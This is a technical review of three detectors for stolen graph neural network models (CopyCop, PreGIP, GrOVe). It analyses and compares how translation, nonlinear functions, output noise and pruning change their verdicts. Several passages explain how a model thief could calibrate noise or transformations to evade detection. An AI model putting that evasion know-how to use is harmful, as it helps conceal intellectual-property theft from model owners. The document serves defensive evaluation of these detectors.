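Nandakumar and Chakrabarti also argue that a thief can't recognise the queries, because the graphs look realistic and the thief doesn't know which node and direction matter. But the verifier must submit each graph twice, before and after the step. A thief who logs queries could compare the two versions and find the node and the direction. The thief's service could then shift the answer by a fixed relative amount whenever a near-duplicate arrives, which would give every point the same q. The verifier could respond by spreading the pairs over several accounts. The experiments don't test this attack or the response to it.

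### Transformations that strain the theory

For transformations other than rotation, uniform scaling and added zeros, the guarantee depends on how unevenly φ stretches distances. Suppose φ keeps the origin fixed and multiplies every distance by a factor between c and C. It can raise q at the stationary points by at most a factor of C/c, and lower q at the control points by at most the same factor. The bound on a copy's ratio therefore grows by a factor of (C/c)².

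If a thief multiplies one coordinate by 10, this factor is 100. The actual effect can be much smaller. Multiplying the first coordinate in the example by 10 raises the victim's ratio from 0.041 to 0.057, and multiplying the second by 10 lowers it to 0.010. A random square matrix often stretches one direction tens of times more than another, which makes the bound useless. Even so, such matrices changed at most 2% of verdicts in CopyCop's experiments.

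Translation doesn't satisfy the condition because it moves the origin. It leaves every slope unchanged, so it preserves the stationary points, but it changes the embedding length that CopyCop divides by. For example, adding (−3, 3.1) to the victim's embeddings moves the query point's embedding from (3, −3) to (0, 0.1). The step still changes this embedding by only 0.014, but that is now 14% of its length. At the control point, q is 10%, so the ratio rises from 0.04 to 1.4 and the copy looks independent.

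Dividing by length creates this weakness, and the verifier could remove it by comparing average absolute changes instead. The ratio would then be 0.02 for the victim and 0.90 for the independent model, whatever constant the thief adds. But a few graphs with very long embeddings could dominate the averages. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti report no test of this variant, although translations changed up to 26% of CopyCop's verdicts.

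Cubing causes a different problem, because the slope of the cube is zero at zero. If a step at a control point moves the embedding from (0, 5) to (0.4, 5), q is 0.08. After cubing, the same step moves it from (0, 125) to (0.064, 125), and q is only 0.0005. The copy then appears stationary at a point where the victim isn't. The victim's own stationary points remain detectable, but cubing lowers q at the controls, which raises the ratio. Cubing can be nearly harmless where no coordinate is near zero. In the running example, it raises the victim's ratio only from 0.04 to 0.05.

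The table lists what follows from the algebra for a perfect copy.

| Transformation | Keeps the victim's stationary points | Creates new ones | Effect on the ratio β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, permutation, uniform scaling, added zeros | yes | no | none |
| Translation | yes | no | can change it through the lengths |
| General invertible matrix | yes | no | at most a factor of (C/c)² |
| Exponential, sinh, arctan, tanh, sigmoid | yes | no | can change it |
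| Cube, fifth power | yes | where coordinates are zero | can change it |
| Normalisation to unit length | yes | where only the length was changing | can change it |
| Projection to fewer dimensions | yes | where only discarded directions were changing | can change it |

### Networks made of flat pieces

The theorems about β also assume that the victim's embeddings are twice differentiable, with bounded second derivatives. All five architectures in the experiments use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is not differentiable at zero. *Lower and Upper Bounds for Numbers of Linear Regions* (Chen, Wang and Xiong, 2022) shows that a graph convolutional network with ReLU is a piecewise linear function of the node features, meaning that the feature space divides into regions within which the slopes are constant.

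Nandakumar and Chakrabarti point out that their assumption only has to hold around the query points. It does hold inside a single region, but stationary points there look different from those in the example, because either the whole region is stationary in a given direction or none of it is. The slope will usually be exactly zero only if ReLU has switched off every unit that would pass on a change in that direction. For instance, if the victim used max(0, x₁ − 1) + max(0, −x₁ − 1) instead of x₁², its embedding would not depend on x₁ anywhere between −1 and 1.

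If the search finds such a region, the test works better than the theory predicts, because a small step changes nothing. If it finds only a gently sloping region, the change is proportional to δ, as it is at the control points, so a smaller step no longer reduces the victim's ratio.

The regions may also be so small that this hardly matters. By Chen and colleagues' formula, a single layer with one input feature and five output features can divide the feature space of a three-node graph into 216 regions, and the number grows rapidly with depth. Over a step that crosses many regions, the network's output would be close to a smooth curve. The CopyCop experiments don't show which of these cases is typical.

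### Do separately trained models share stationary points?

CopyCop shares a weakness with alignment. An independent model that had learned a rotated version of the victim's embeddings would look like a copy because it would have the same stationary points. It would also meet Nandakumar and Chakrabarti's formal definition of a surrogate, which describes how two models' outputs are related, not how the models were trained.

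Their evidence against this is the distribution of percentile scores for independent models, which peaks around 50. If an independent model shared a fraction 1 − γ of the victim's stationary points, and the rest were ordinary points for it, its expected score would be about 50γ. With γ = 0.1 that would be 5, so scores near 50 imply that the models share few stationary points. This is good evidence about the typical independent model, but false accusations come from the lower tail of the distribution, which pools all datasets and architectures. The hardest case is an independent model with the same architecture and training data as the victim, for which Nandakumar and Chakrabarti give no separate results.

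Some research on other questions suggests that good models learn similar embeddings. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) report in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* that networks trained separately on the same data learn embeddings with nearly the same angles between examples. They trained about 2,000 graph models on the Cora citation network with different seeds, depths and other settings, and compared them by describing each node by its cosine similarity to 300 fixed anchor nodes. Models that classified nodes more accurately tended to be more similar to a well-performing reference model. If slopes follow the same pattern, the most accurate rivals would be the most likely to be falsely accused.

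But similar angles between real nodes don't guarantee similar slopes. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) studied something much closer to CopyCop's assumption, though with images. They trained two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each image, they searched for another input to which the first network gave almost the same embedding, using the same relative change as CopyCop's q. They then used CKA, the similarity score for comparing embeddings without aligning them, to check whether the second network also gave the two inputs similar embeddings.

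The two networks' embeddings of ordinary images had a CKA of 0.97, but their score for shared invariances was only about 0.6. So two models can have very similar embeddings of real data and still be invariant to different changes in the input. When Nanda and colleagues chose inputs whose embeddings were indistinguishable in the first network but different in the second, the score for shared invariances fell below 0.1. CopyCop doesn't use this method, but a verifier could adapt it to search for points that are stationary for the victim and not for several known independent models, which should increase γ.

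In the same experiment, the two networks' score rose to about 0.93 when both went through adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. This calls for caution because, if the result carries over to graphs, two firms that independently train for robustness could end up with many of the same stationary points.

*FlyHack* (2026) provides a smaller piece of evidence from the input gradients of vision models. These gradients measure how a model's output responds to small changes in each part of the input. Their average cosine similarity was −0.08 between convolutional networks of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.14 between models that share a training objective and an architecture based on the wiring of the fly's visual system. Both values are close to zero, so these models respond to small changes in largely unrelated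 ways. But the comparison includes few convolutional networks, and models with unrelated gradients could still share points where the gradient is zero.

Theory does not settle this question. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) considers models that compute class probabilities from the dot product of an embedding and a vector for each class. If two such models give identical probabilities on all inputs, and their embeddings and class vectors are varied enough, an invertible matrix turns one model's embeddings into the other's. By the chain rule, the two models then have the same stationary points. The variety condition requires more classes than embedding coordinates, which graph models often don't have. For example, PubMed has three classes, and the CopyCop experiments used 32-coordinate embeddings for it.

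Nielsen and colleagues also prove that two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily close, as measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, even when no matrix can match their embeddings. They found substantial differences of this kind between some image classifiers with similarly good accuracy. Two accurate rival models may therefore have very different stationary points, although the theory doesn't require this.

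The evidence for graph networks is indirect. In *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022) trained 50 models with different starting weights for each of two architectures on seven datasets. A second model gave a different label to up to a third of the nodes that the first model misclassified. When they compared the models layer by layer with CKA, the first layers were extremely similar, while layers closer to the output generally differed more.

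This pattern could both help and hurt CopyCop. Embeddings come from the last layers, where models differ most. But if a change in a node's features doesn't change the first layer's output, it can't change any later layer's output either. Independent models are therefore most likely to share any stationary points that arise in the first layer.

How much models vary between training runs also depends on the architecture. Morris and colleagues found that GraphSAGE embeddings varied less than those of GCN or GIN on both Cora and ogbn-arxiv. CopyCop also does worst on GraphSAGE out of these three architectures. This could be because more consistent models share more stationary points, but three architectures are too few to establish a connection.

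The number of coordinates also affects how similar repeated runs are. Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, trained more than 150,000 embeddings with between 4 and 4,096 coordinates. Repeated runs of node2vec generally became more alike as the number of coordinates grew, but runs of GraphSAGE often became less alike or showed no steady trend. A γ estimated for embeddings with few coordinates may therefore not apply to embeddings with many.

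### Detection after extraction

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti tested CopyCop on the same 14 datasets and five architectures as PreGIP. The datasets range from molecules to financial networks. They trained models on two splits of each dataset, treated each model in turn as the victim, and extracted surrogates of all five architectures from it. The table shows how well the percentile score separated undisguised surrogates from independent models.

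| Victim architecture | Average AUC | Datasets with an AUC of 1.00 | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.00 | 14 of 14 | 1.00 |
| MixHop | 0.99 | 12 of 14 | 0.93 (PubMed, Coco) |
| GIN | 0.96 | 12 of 14 | 0.64 (Amazon) |
| GraphSAGE | 0.91 | 8 of 14 | 0.64 (HIV, DBLP) |
| ARMA | 0.89 | 5 of 14 | 0.67 (Amazon) |

These results are strong overall, with a higher average than the adapted PreGIP watermark for every architecture. They also show that a copy's architecture doesn't have to match the victim's. But detection was uneven. On Amazon, it was perfect for three architectures and not much better than chance for the other two.

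As with PreGIP, the individual figures seem to rest on few comparisons. The imperfect AUCs match multiples of 1/14 for GIN, GraphSAGE and MixHop and of 1/18 for ARMA, which suggests 14 and 18 comparisons respectively. With 14 comparisons, an AUC of 0.64 would mean that nine came out right. Even 14 correct comparisons, if independent, would be compatible with a true AUC of about 0.81. The averages over 14 datasets are more reliable than any single entry.

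CopyCop comes close to its best AUC with only 20 to 40 stationary points. With 40 stationary points and 40 control points, the verifier needs two embeddings per point from the suspect, or 160 in total. Unlike GrOVe, CopyCop doesn't require a classifier trained on surrogates, but the verifier still needs some independent models to set a threshold.

Searching for stationary points takes most of the computation. The time per point increases with the number of embedding coordinates, which affects it more than the size of the graph does. This time is shortest for GCN and longest for ARMA. The embeddings had 8 coordinates for eleven of the 14 datasets, 32 for two, and 64 for QM9. CopyCop's running time and accuracy on the 256-coordinate embeddings in GrOVe's experiments are unknown.

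## Which detectors fail under which transformations?

Algebra shows that CopyCop can give wrong results after shifts, PreGIP's ratio of distances after powers, and GrOVe after almost any change of coordinates, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real models. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti made the only broad comparison. They applied their twenty transformations to the embeddings of extracted surrogates and averaged the results over the 14 datasets from their other tests.

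### Counting changed verdicts

Each detector scores every suspect model, and comparing the scores of a surrogate and an independent model identifies one of them as the copy. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti make this comparison, transform the surrogate's embeddings, recompute its score and compare again. They measure the flip rate, which is the share of comparisons whose result changes.

Suppose five independent models have CopyCop scores of 30, 45, 50, 55 and 60, where a lower score is more suspicious. A surrogate with a score of 10 is more suspicious than all five. If a transformation raises its score to 48, it becomes less suspicious than the models at 30 and 45. Two of the five comparisons have reversed, so the flip rate is 40%.

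The table gives the lowest and highest flip rates among the five victim architectures. "Separate scaling" multiplies each coordinate by its own random factor between 1 and 10. Normalisation to unit L1 norm divides an embedding by the sum of its coordinates' absolute values, and normalisation to unit L2 norm divides it by its Euclidean length.

| Type | Transformation | CopyCop | PreGIP | GrOVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
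| Linear, same dimension | Permutation | 0% | 0% | 0–15% |
| | Rotation | 0% | 0% | 0–16% |
| | Rotation, scaling by 5 | 0% | 0% | 0–48% |
| | Random square matrix | 1–2% | 1–7% | 0–35% |
| | Random square matrix, separate scaling | 1–3% | 2–7% | 7–53% |
| Linear, five times the dimension | Up-projection, rotation, scaling by 5 | 0% | 0% | cannot run |
| | Random tall matrix | 0–1% | 0–4% | cannot run |
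| | Random tall matrix, separate scaling | 1% | 0–4% | cannot run |
| Translation | Every coordinate by 1 | 2–21% | 0% | 0% |
| | Each coordinate by 1 to 5 | 3–26% | 0% | 0% |
| | Each coordinate by 1 to 10 | 3–26% | 0% | 0% |
| Elementwise, levelling off | arctan | 0–4% | 3–45% | 0–1% |
| | tanh | 0–5% | 8–48% | 0–1% |
| | Sigmoid | 2–21% | 2–43% | 0% |
| Elementwise, growing | sinh | 1–16% | 9–77% | 0–12% |
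| | exp | 9–40% | 11–77% | 0–27% |
| | Cube | 5–17% | 9–77% | 0–21% |
| | Fifth power | 5–21% | 16–77% | 4–25% |
| Normalisation | Unit L1 norm | 0–6% | 18–56% | 0–2% |
| | Unit L2 norm | 0–6% | 15–57% | 0–7% |

Rotation, permutation and uniform scaling never change a verdict by CopyCop or PreGIP, which agrees with the algebra. Random matrices change few verdicts, and tall ones change even fewer than square ones, probably because they stretch space more evenly. A large random matrix with five times as many rows as columns stretches the most affected direction only about 2.6 times as much as the least affected. The ratio is usually much larger for a square matrix. Raising the dimension therefore does little to help a thief evade CopyCop or PreGIP, but it prevents GrOVe from running.

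GrOVe's results under linear transformations depend on the victim model's architecture. Rotating the embeddings and scaling them by 5 changes 48% of verdicts for ARMA, 32% for GIN and 28% for GraphSAGE, but none for GCN or MixHop.

PreGIP does worst under elementwise functions and normalisation, particularly with GIN victims. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti write that the exponential affects PreGIP much more than CopyCop, but this is true only because of GIN. Across the other four architectures, the exponential changes an average of 25.5% of PreGIP's verdicts and 24.8% of CopyCop's.

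Whether a transformation loses information is a poor predictor of how many of CopyCop's verdicts it changes. Normalisation loses information but changes at most 6% of verdicts, while translation loses none and changes up to 26%.

### Shifts hidden inside other functions

The sigmoid and tanh functions have the same S shape, yet sigmoid does much more damage to CopyCop. The reason is an identity:

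sigmoid(x) = ½ (1 + tanh(x/2)).

Sigmoid(x) equals ½(tanh(x/2) + 1), and multiplying embeddings by ½ doesn't change CopyCop's score. For CopyCop, applying sigmoid is therefore equivalent to applying tanh to half of each coordinate and then adding 1. The flip rates for individual architectures suggest that adding 1 causes nearly all of the harm to CopyCop's performance.

| CopyCop's flip rate | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | ARMA | MixHop |
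|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 3% | 0% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Sigmoid | 7% | 2% | 14% | 21% | 12% |
| Translation by 1 | 8% | 2% | 14% | 21% | 12% |
| sinh | 9% | 1% | 4% | 16% | 7% |
| exp | 13% | 9% | 20% | 40% | 26% |

The exponential may change some verdicts in the same way. Near zero, exp(x) is approximately 1 + x, so it shifts small values by about 1, while sinh(x) is approximately x and barely changes them. Sinh changes fewer verdicts than the exponential for every architecture.

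Scaling and translation don't change PreGIP's ratio, so sigmoid affects it like a weaker form of tanh. As expected, PreGIP's flip rates are lower under sigmoid than under tanh for all five architectures. For GraphSAGE, the rate is 2% under sigmoid and 15% under tanh.

Translation misleads CopyCop by changing the lengths that the test divides by. The search for stationary points also divides by length, which may make this worse. The search scores a point with a slope of 0.5 and an embedding of length 10 the same as one with a slope of 0.05 and length 1. If the thief adds a constant much larger than either embedding, the two lengths become almost equal, and the change divided by length is then about ten times as large at the steeper point. This explanation is a conjecture, but it is consistent with the finding that widening the range of shifts from 1–5 to 1–10 raises the flip rates by at most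 four points, since a larger constant changes little once the constant dominates the length.

If the conjecture is right, the verifier would need to make two changes to repair the test: compare absolute changes, and stop dividing by length in the search so that it looks for small slopes instead of long embeddings.

### What the averages depend on

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti report average flip rates of 1% to 10% for CopyCop, 5% to 28% for PreGIP and 15% to 26% for GrOVe, depending on the architecture. GrOVe fails under the three transformations that change the embedding dimension, because its test can't run and returns no verdict. Its averages count each of these failures as a 100% flip rate, although no verdict changed. Together, the three failures contribute 15 percentage points to each average.

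The averages below give every transformation and architecture equal weight. They are calculated from the published flip rates, which are whole percentages, so small differences between averages mean little.

| Transformations included | CopyCop | PreGIP | GrOVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20, with GrOVe at 100% where it cannot run | 6.1% | 14.3% | 21.0% |
| The 17 that keep the dimension | 7.1% | 16.6% | 7.1% |
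| 5 linear ones among the 17 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 16.5% |
| The other 12 | 9.7% | 22.9% | 3.2% |
| The 5 linear ones and 3 translations | 5.7% | 0.9% | 10.3% |

On the 17 transformations that all three detectors can handle, GrOVe and CopyCop have the same average, but CopyCop is far more robust to linear transformations and GrOVe to the rest. Over all 17, GrOVe's average is lower than CopyCop's for GCN (0.6% against 4.6%) and MixHop (1.8% against 8.1%), but higher for GIN (8.2% against 1.9%) and GraphSAGE (12.2% against 8.6%). For ARMA, both averages are between 12% and 13%.

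Refitting can undo linear transformations and translations, so they are the easiest way for a thief to disguise a stolen model. Across these eight transformations, PreGIP has the lowest average flip rate, and CopyCop's is about six times as high, entirely because of translation. The ranking of the detectors therefore depends on which transformations are tested and how many versions of each.

An average over transformations also understates the threat from a thief who knows which detector the owner uses, because the thief can choose the transformation that works best against it. The most effective of the 17 transformations for each architecture changes an average of 22% of CopyCop's verdicts, 34% of GrOVe's and 54% of PreGIP's. CopyCop is clearly the most robust by this measure, and its lead over GrOVe grows if the thief can also change the dimension.

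A thief who doesn't know the detector could combine transformations, for example by raising the dimension, cubing the coordinates and adding a constant. Each step targets a different detector. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti test combinations of linear transformations but none that mix these types, so there are no measurements of their combined effect.

### A changed verdict can be a corrected one

The flip rate measures how often a transformation changes a detector's choice, not whether the choice is correct. A detector that wrongly picks an independent model both before and after the transformation scores a perfect 0%, while one that changes from the wrong choice to the right one is penalised.

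The flip rate becomes more informative in combination with the AUC before the transformation. If there are no ties, the AUC is the share of comparisons that the detector gets right. Call this share a and the flip rate f. Let r be the share of comparisons that go from right to wrong and w the share that go from wrong to right. Then r + w = f, and the new AUC is

a′ = a − r + w.

Because r can't exceed a and w can't exceed 1 − a, the new AUC lies between |a − f| and 1 − |1 − a − f|. For example, with a = 0.8 and f = 0.3, it lies between 0.5 and 0.9.

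For each architecture, the table shows these bounds for the transformation with the highest flip rate. Its values depend on the assumption that the published AUCs and flip rates come from the same comparisons.

| Victim | CopyCop: AUC before | Highest flip rate | Possible AUC after | PreGIP: AUC before | Highest flip rate | Possible AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.00 | 13% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 22% | 0.63–0.93 |
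| GIN | 0.96 | 9% | 0.87–0.95 | 0.65 | 77% | 0.12–0.58 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.91 | 21% | 0.70–0.88 | 0.77 | 54% | 0.23–0.69 |
| ARMA | 0.89 | 40% | 0.49–0.71 | 0.76 | 72% | 0.04–0.52 |
| MixHop | 0.99 | 26% | 0.73–0.75 | 0.81 | 44% | 0.37–0.75 |

CopyCop had a perfect AUC for GCN before the exponential transformation, so every flip is a new error and the AUC afterwards must be about 0.87. Even under the most damaging transformation, CopyCop remains a useful test for four of the five architectures, but for ARMA it might be no better than guessing.

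PreGIP's results for GIN show that flips go in both directions. The adapted test was right in only 65% of comparisons before the transformation, so at least 12 of the 77 percentage points must be flips from wrong to right. The 77% rate is the same for exp, sinh, the cube and the fifth power. One possible reason is that GIN sums the vectors of each node's neighbours, which can produce large coordinates, and all four functions stretch large values so strongly that a few graphs determine the ratio. The published results are not enough to check this.

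Averaging over 14 datasets also hides how much the flip rate varies between them. CopyCop's 40% for ARMA could mean that the exponential reverses every verdict on five or six datasets and none on the others, or that it reverses about 40% on each. In the first case, an owner could find out in advance whether the test is safe for a particular kind of graph. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti give no flip rates by dataset and no confidence intervals. If CopyCop makes 14 comparisons per dataset, as its AUCs for most architectures suggest, each average covers 196 comparisons, many of which share a model. A difference of a few points between two entries could therefore easily be due to chance.

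The flip rate can also miss failures that matter in a dispute, because it depends only on which of two models has the more suspicious score. Suppose GrOVe labels 90% of a surrogate's nodes as similar before a rotation and 20% after it, compared with 10% for every independent model. The surrogate still ranks as the most suspicious model, so the flip rate is 0%, but GrOVe no longer flags it because 20% is below the 50% threshold. Lowering the threshold would fix this only if the verifier knew that the suspect had rotated its embeddings.

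Finally, the experiment transforms the embeddings of surrogates but not of independent models. A firm that hasn't copied a model may also normalise its embeddings or pass them through a sigmoid for ordinary engineering reasons. The flip rates therefore don't show whether such processing makes an independent model look like a copy.

### GrOVe's puzzling zeros

Translation, which adds as much as 10 to each coordinate of a copy, changes none of GrOVe's verdicts for any architecture. This is unexpected because GrOVe compares coordinates by subtracting them, so the translated copy should look very different from the victim. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti don't explain this result, and any explanation is conjecture.

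Their version of GrOVe may subtract each model's average embedding before the comparison, which would cancel any translation. Suppose the victim gives four nodes the values −1, 1, −1 and 1 in one coordinate. An exact copy has the same values, and an independent model has 1, 1, −1 and −1. The table shows the average squared difference from the victim.

| Suspect | Without centring | With centring |
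|---|---|---|
| Independent model | 2 | 2 |
| Exact copy | 0 | 0 |
| Copy shifted by 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Copy shrunk to a tenth | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Copy scaled by 5 | 16 | 16 |

With centring, a shifted or shrunken copy still looks closer to the victim than the independent model does, while a stretched copy looks further away. This resembles the measured results, in which GrOVe is hardly affected by translation, arctan, tanh, sigmoid and normalisation, most of which can shrink embeddings, and is affected more by scaling by 5, the exponential and the powers. But GrOVe uses a trained classifier instead of a simple average, and Waheed and colleagues don't describe it as using centring.

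Centring doesn't explain why rotation has so little effect. A rotated copy should be about as far from the victim as an independent model with embeddings of similar length. If GrOVe was nearly perfect before the rotation, about half of its verdicts should change, but no more than 16% do for any architecture. The independent models' embeddings may be much longer than the victim's, in which case a rotated copy would still be closer to the victim than they are. Scaling by 5 would then reduce this difference in distance, as it appears to do for GIN, GraphSAGE and ARMA.

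Another possible explanation is that GrOVe was already wrong in many comparisons before the embeddings were transformed. If it already rated a surrogate as less similar to the victim than an independent model, moving the surrogate further away would not change the result. This could explain the zeros under both rotation and translation, including those for GCN and MixHop. GrOVe's AUC before transformation would help test this explanation, but Nandakumar and Chakrabarti report that figure only for CopyCop and PreGIP.

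Other researchers' results suggest that GrOVe usually works on untransformed embeddings, though less reliably when the suspect differs from the models used to train its classifier. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Black-box Ownership Verification for Graph Neural Networks*, reran GrOVe on five datasets. They trained the classifier on two-layer GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE models, then tested it on suspects that had three layers, an architecture it hadn't seen (GIN or a simplified GCN), or both. They also varied whether the verifier's practice surrogates and the thief's surrogate came from queries on the same nodes. The table gives the average accuracy over the five datasets, calculated from their results, with the lowest dataset's accuracy in brackets.

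| Suspect models | Same query nodes | Different query nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar architecture and depth | 99.1% (95.6%) | 97.2% (90.6%) |
| An extra layer | 96.3% (84.4%) | 93.8% (77.8%) |
| New architecture | 97.5% (92.5%) | 91.7% (84.2%) |
| New architecture and an extra layer | 90.8% (72.5%) | 90.0% (80.0%) |

Many of the errors were false positives. On Amazon, with different query nodes, a new architecture and an extra layer, GrOVe flagged 38% of independent models. Waheed and colleagues found a rate of at most 3.4%, but under easier conditions.

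These figures can't replace the missing baseline. Zhou and colleagues used hidden layers with 256 units, whereas most of the embeddings in the CopyCop experiments have only 8 coordinates, so GrOVe's classifier has far fewer features to use. The CopyCop paper also doesn't report which architectures the classifier saw in training. If GrOVe's AUC for ARMA was 1.00 before rotation, a flip rate of 16% would reduce it to 0.84, which is still fairly good. If it was 0.60, the same flip rate could leave it anywhere from 0.44 to 0.76.

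### A comparison by one detector's inventors

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti invented CopyCop, chose the transformations and adapted PreGIP to score embeddings. That doesn't make their results wrong, and they released their code and included translation and the exponential, which hurt CopyCop. But rival detectors often do worse when tested by people who didn't design them, and choices such as how to train GrOVe's classifier could change its results considerably.

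Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison independently. Zhou and colleagues tested GrOVe only on unmodified outputs. Waheed and colleagues rely on inspection to rule out transformations, so they report no flip rates of their own. Zhang and colleagues tested POSTER only on images and text.

The twelve defences in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues include none of the three detectors, but they do include a fingerprint called Integrity, which compares a suspect model's answers to chosen queries with the victim's. Before any transformation, surrogates reproduced an average of 48% of that fingerprint on a graph of computer products and 51% on a graph of photography products. A flip rate would not show that the result was already weak.

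## What do noise, pruning and retraining do to the tests?

The twenty transformations in the CopyCop comparison are all fixed functions of the embedding, so two inputs that share an embedding still share one afterwards. Noise, pruning and retraining remove this guarantee. A thief who adds random noise returns different answers to the same query, and a thief who prunes or retrains the copy can give different embeddings to inputs that share one in the victim model. No inverse map undoes these changes, and the proof that the victim's stationary points are also stationary points of the copy no longer applies.

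### How much noise hides a copy?

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti give two reasons why adding noise to the output shouldn't help a thief evade CopyCop, but they didn't measure either effect. Noise makes the embeddings less useful, and the thief doesn't know how much noise is enough, because the threshold depends on the scores of independent models that the thief hasn't seen.

The second reason is weak. They suggest that a verifier could set the threshold from the distribution of scores across all their datasets and architectures, but they published that distribution, so a thief can use it too. A thief can also run the test in advance. The thief treats the undisguised copy as the victim, finds its stationary points, trains a few independent models, and raises the noise until the noisy copy scores like those models.

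Whether the first reason holds depends on how much noise CopyCop tolerates. What follows is analysis, not measurement. CopyCop compares a node's embedding before and after a step of length δ in its features. Suppose the thief adds fresh, independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d coordinates. The verifier then sees the difference

[h(xᵢ + δw) + η′] − [h(xᵢ) + η] ≈ δ∇h + (η′ − η).

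The variances of the two noise terms add, so each coordinate of η′ − η has standard deviation σ√2, and the whole vector has length about σ√(2d). The signal at a control point has length δ‖∇h‖. CopyCop becomes unreliable once the noise is about as large as the signal, and a smaller step δ makes it less reliable because it shrinks the signal but not the noise.

In this example, embeddings have 8 coordinates, as in most of the CopyCop experiments, and a length of 10. A step of δ = 0.1 moves the embedding by 0.4 at control points, where the slope is assumed to be 4, and by δ², or 0.01, at the victim's stationary points, where only curvature moves it. Without noise, CopyCop's ratio of the second change to the first is 0.025, which clearly indicates a copy. With σ = 0.1, the noise in each difference has a length of about 0.1 × √16 = 0.4. Because the noise is independent of the step's effect, their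 squared lengths add, and the typical change becomes 0.40 at stationary points and 0.57 at control points. The ratio rises to 0.71, so the copy looks independent.

This noise moves each embedding by about 0.28, or 3% of its length, and a customer may hardly notice. Only the noise perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary can change its predictions, and that component has a standard deviation of 0.1 here. It would push a node 0.5 away from the boundary across it less than once in a million queries, but a node 0.1 away would cross 16% of the time. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how many nodes lie close to a boundary. If the classes are well separated, a thief could hide from the basic version of CopyCop while losing little accuracy.

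The closest measurements are of noise that the victim adds to deter theft. *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* repeated Shen and colleagues' experiment on the ACM graph with a stronger attack, and again found that even large amounts of noise left the thief with a useful surrogate. A thief's customers can likewise average out noise when training a classifier, but not when classifying a single new node from one noisy answer.

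### What more queries and larger steps recover

If each query gets fresh noise, the verifier can send every query 100 times and average the answers. That reduces the noise in each difference from 0.4 to 0.04 and the ratio from 0.71 to about 0.10. But with 40 stationary and 40 control points, the test then takes 16,000 queries instead of 160.

The verifier can use fewer queries by estimating the noise and subtracting it. It can estimate the noise level by sending the same query twice, since any difference between the answers is noise. In the example, the squared change averages about 0.16 at stationary points and 0.32 at control points, and noise contributes 2dσ² = 0.16 to each. Subtracting this leaves roughly zero and 0.16, as for a copy without noise. If the noise is Gaussian and its level is well known, 40 points of each kind determine these averages to within about 0.01 and 0.02. With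 σ = 1, the error at stationary points would be about 1.3, and the verifier would need tens of thousands of points. But that much noise would move each embedding by 28% of its length, which customers are much more likely to notice.

The thief can also compute the noise from the query itself. Identical queries then always get identical answers, so repeating a query doesn't help the verifier remove the noise. If the noise depends only on which node the query concerns, it is the same before and after the step and cancels out of the difference. If it depends on the exact features, the verifier can vary them slightly, which changes the noise but barely affects the embedding. This doesn't work for features that must be whole numbers.

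A larger step strengthens the signal without adding noise, up to a point. In the example, a step of 0.6 lowers the ratio from 0.71 to 0.22. With a step of 2, curvature alone moves the embedding by 4 at stationary points, compared with 8 at control points, so the ratio rises to 0.50. A large step may also produce features that no real node has.

Getting different embeddings for the same node from repeated queries isn't alone evidence of theft. The GraphSAGE models that Waheed and colleagues trained combine random samples of each node's neighbours, 25 in one layer and 10 in the other. An honest service that samples neighbours when it answers queries will also return slightly different embeddings each time.

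Tests that compare whole embeddings over many nodes should be much less sensitive to noise, because the noise is small relative to the quantities they compare. After alignment, the noise in the example adds dσ² = 0.08 to the average squared distance between copy and victim, while the squared length of an embedding is 100. The noise also barely affects the estimated rotation, which is computed from a matrix summed over nodes. The signal in that sum grows with the number of nodes, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number.

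The same applies to PreGIP's ratio of distances. If the two graphs in a watermark pair are 0.1 apart and random graphs are 5 apart, the noise raises the ratio from 0.02 to 0.08, which is still low. The effect on GrOVe is harder to predict because its classifier might rely on coordinates where copies differ from the victim by less than the noise. Neither Waheed and colleagues nor Nandakumar and Chakrabarti report testing a detector under output noise.

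### Pruning the copy

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, usually to reduce the computation it needs. Waheed and colleagues pruned surrogates at ratios from 0.1 (a tenth of the weights) to 0.7, and tested 18 surrogates of each victim at every ratio. They required GrOVe to detect only copies that lost less than 5 percentage points of accuracy, reasoning that a thief wouldn't accept a larger loss.

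In its basic form, GrOVe began to miss copies at a pruning ratio of about 0.2 to 0.3 on five of the six datasets, but the copies' accuracy didn't fall by more than 5 points until the ratio exceeded 0.4. A thief could therefore prune a copy enough to avoid detection and still have a usable model. On the sixth dataset, CoAuthor, GrOVe missed few copies until the ratio reached 0.6. Waheed and colleagues suggest that this is because CoAuthor is the largest dataset.

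They then trained the classifier on ten surrogates instead of two, adding ones pruned at ratios up to 0.4. The retrained classifier identified almost all copies pruned at ratios up to 0.4, and still identified every unpruned copy. There is little sign that retraining made it more likely to misidentify innocent models as copies. The false positive rate fell from 3.4% to 1.4% on Amazon and from 2.2% to zero on ACM, and rose from 0.2% to 0.7% on PubMed.

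Training on altered copies works here because pruned copies keep the victim's coordinate system and differ from the victim in ways that a classifier can learn. It might also work for a function such as tanh, which always distorts a given value in the same way. It doesn't work for random rotations, which leave no pattern in a single node's coordinates. The verifier also has to anticipate the alteration. The experiment used one kind of pruning for both training and testing, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle another kind, such as removing whole hidden units.

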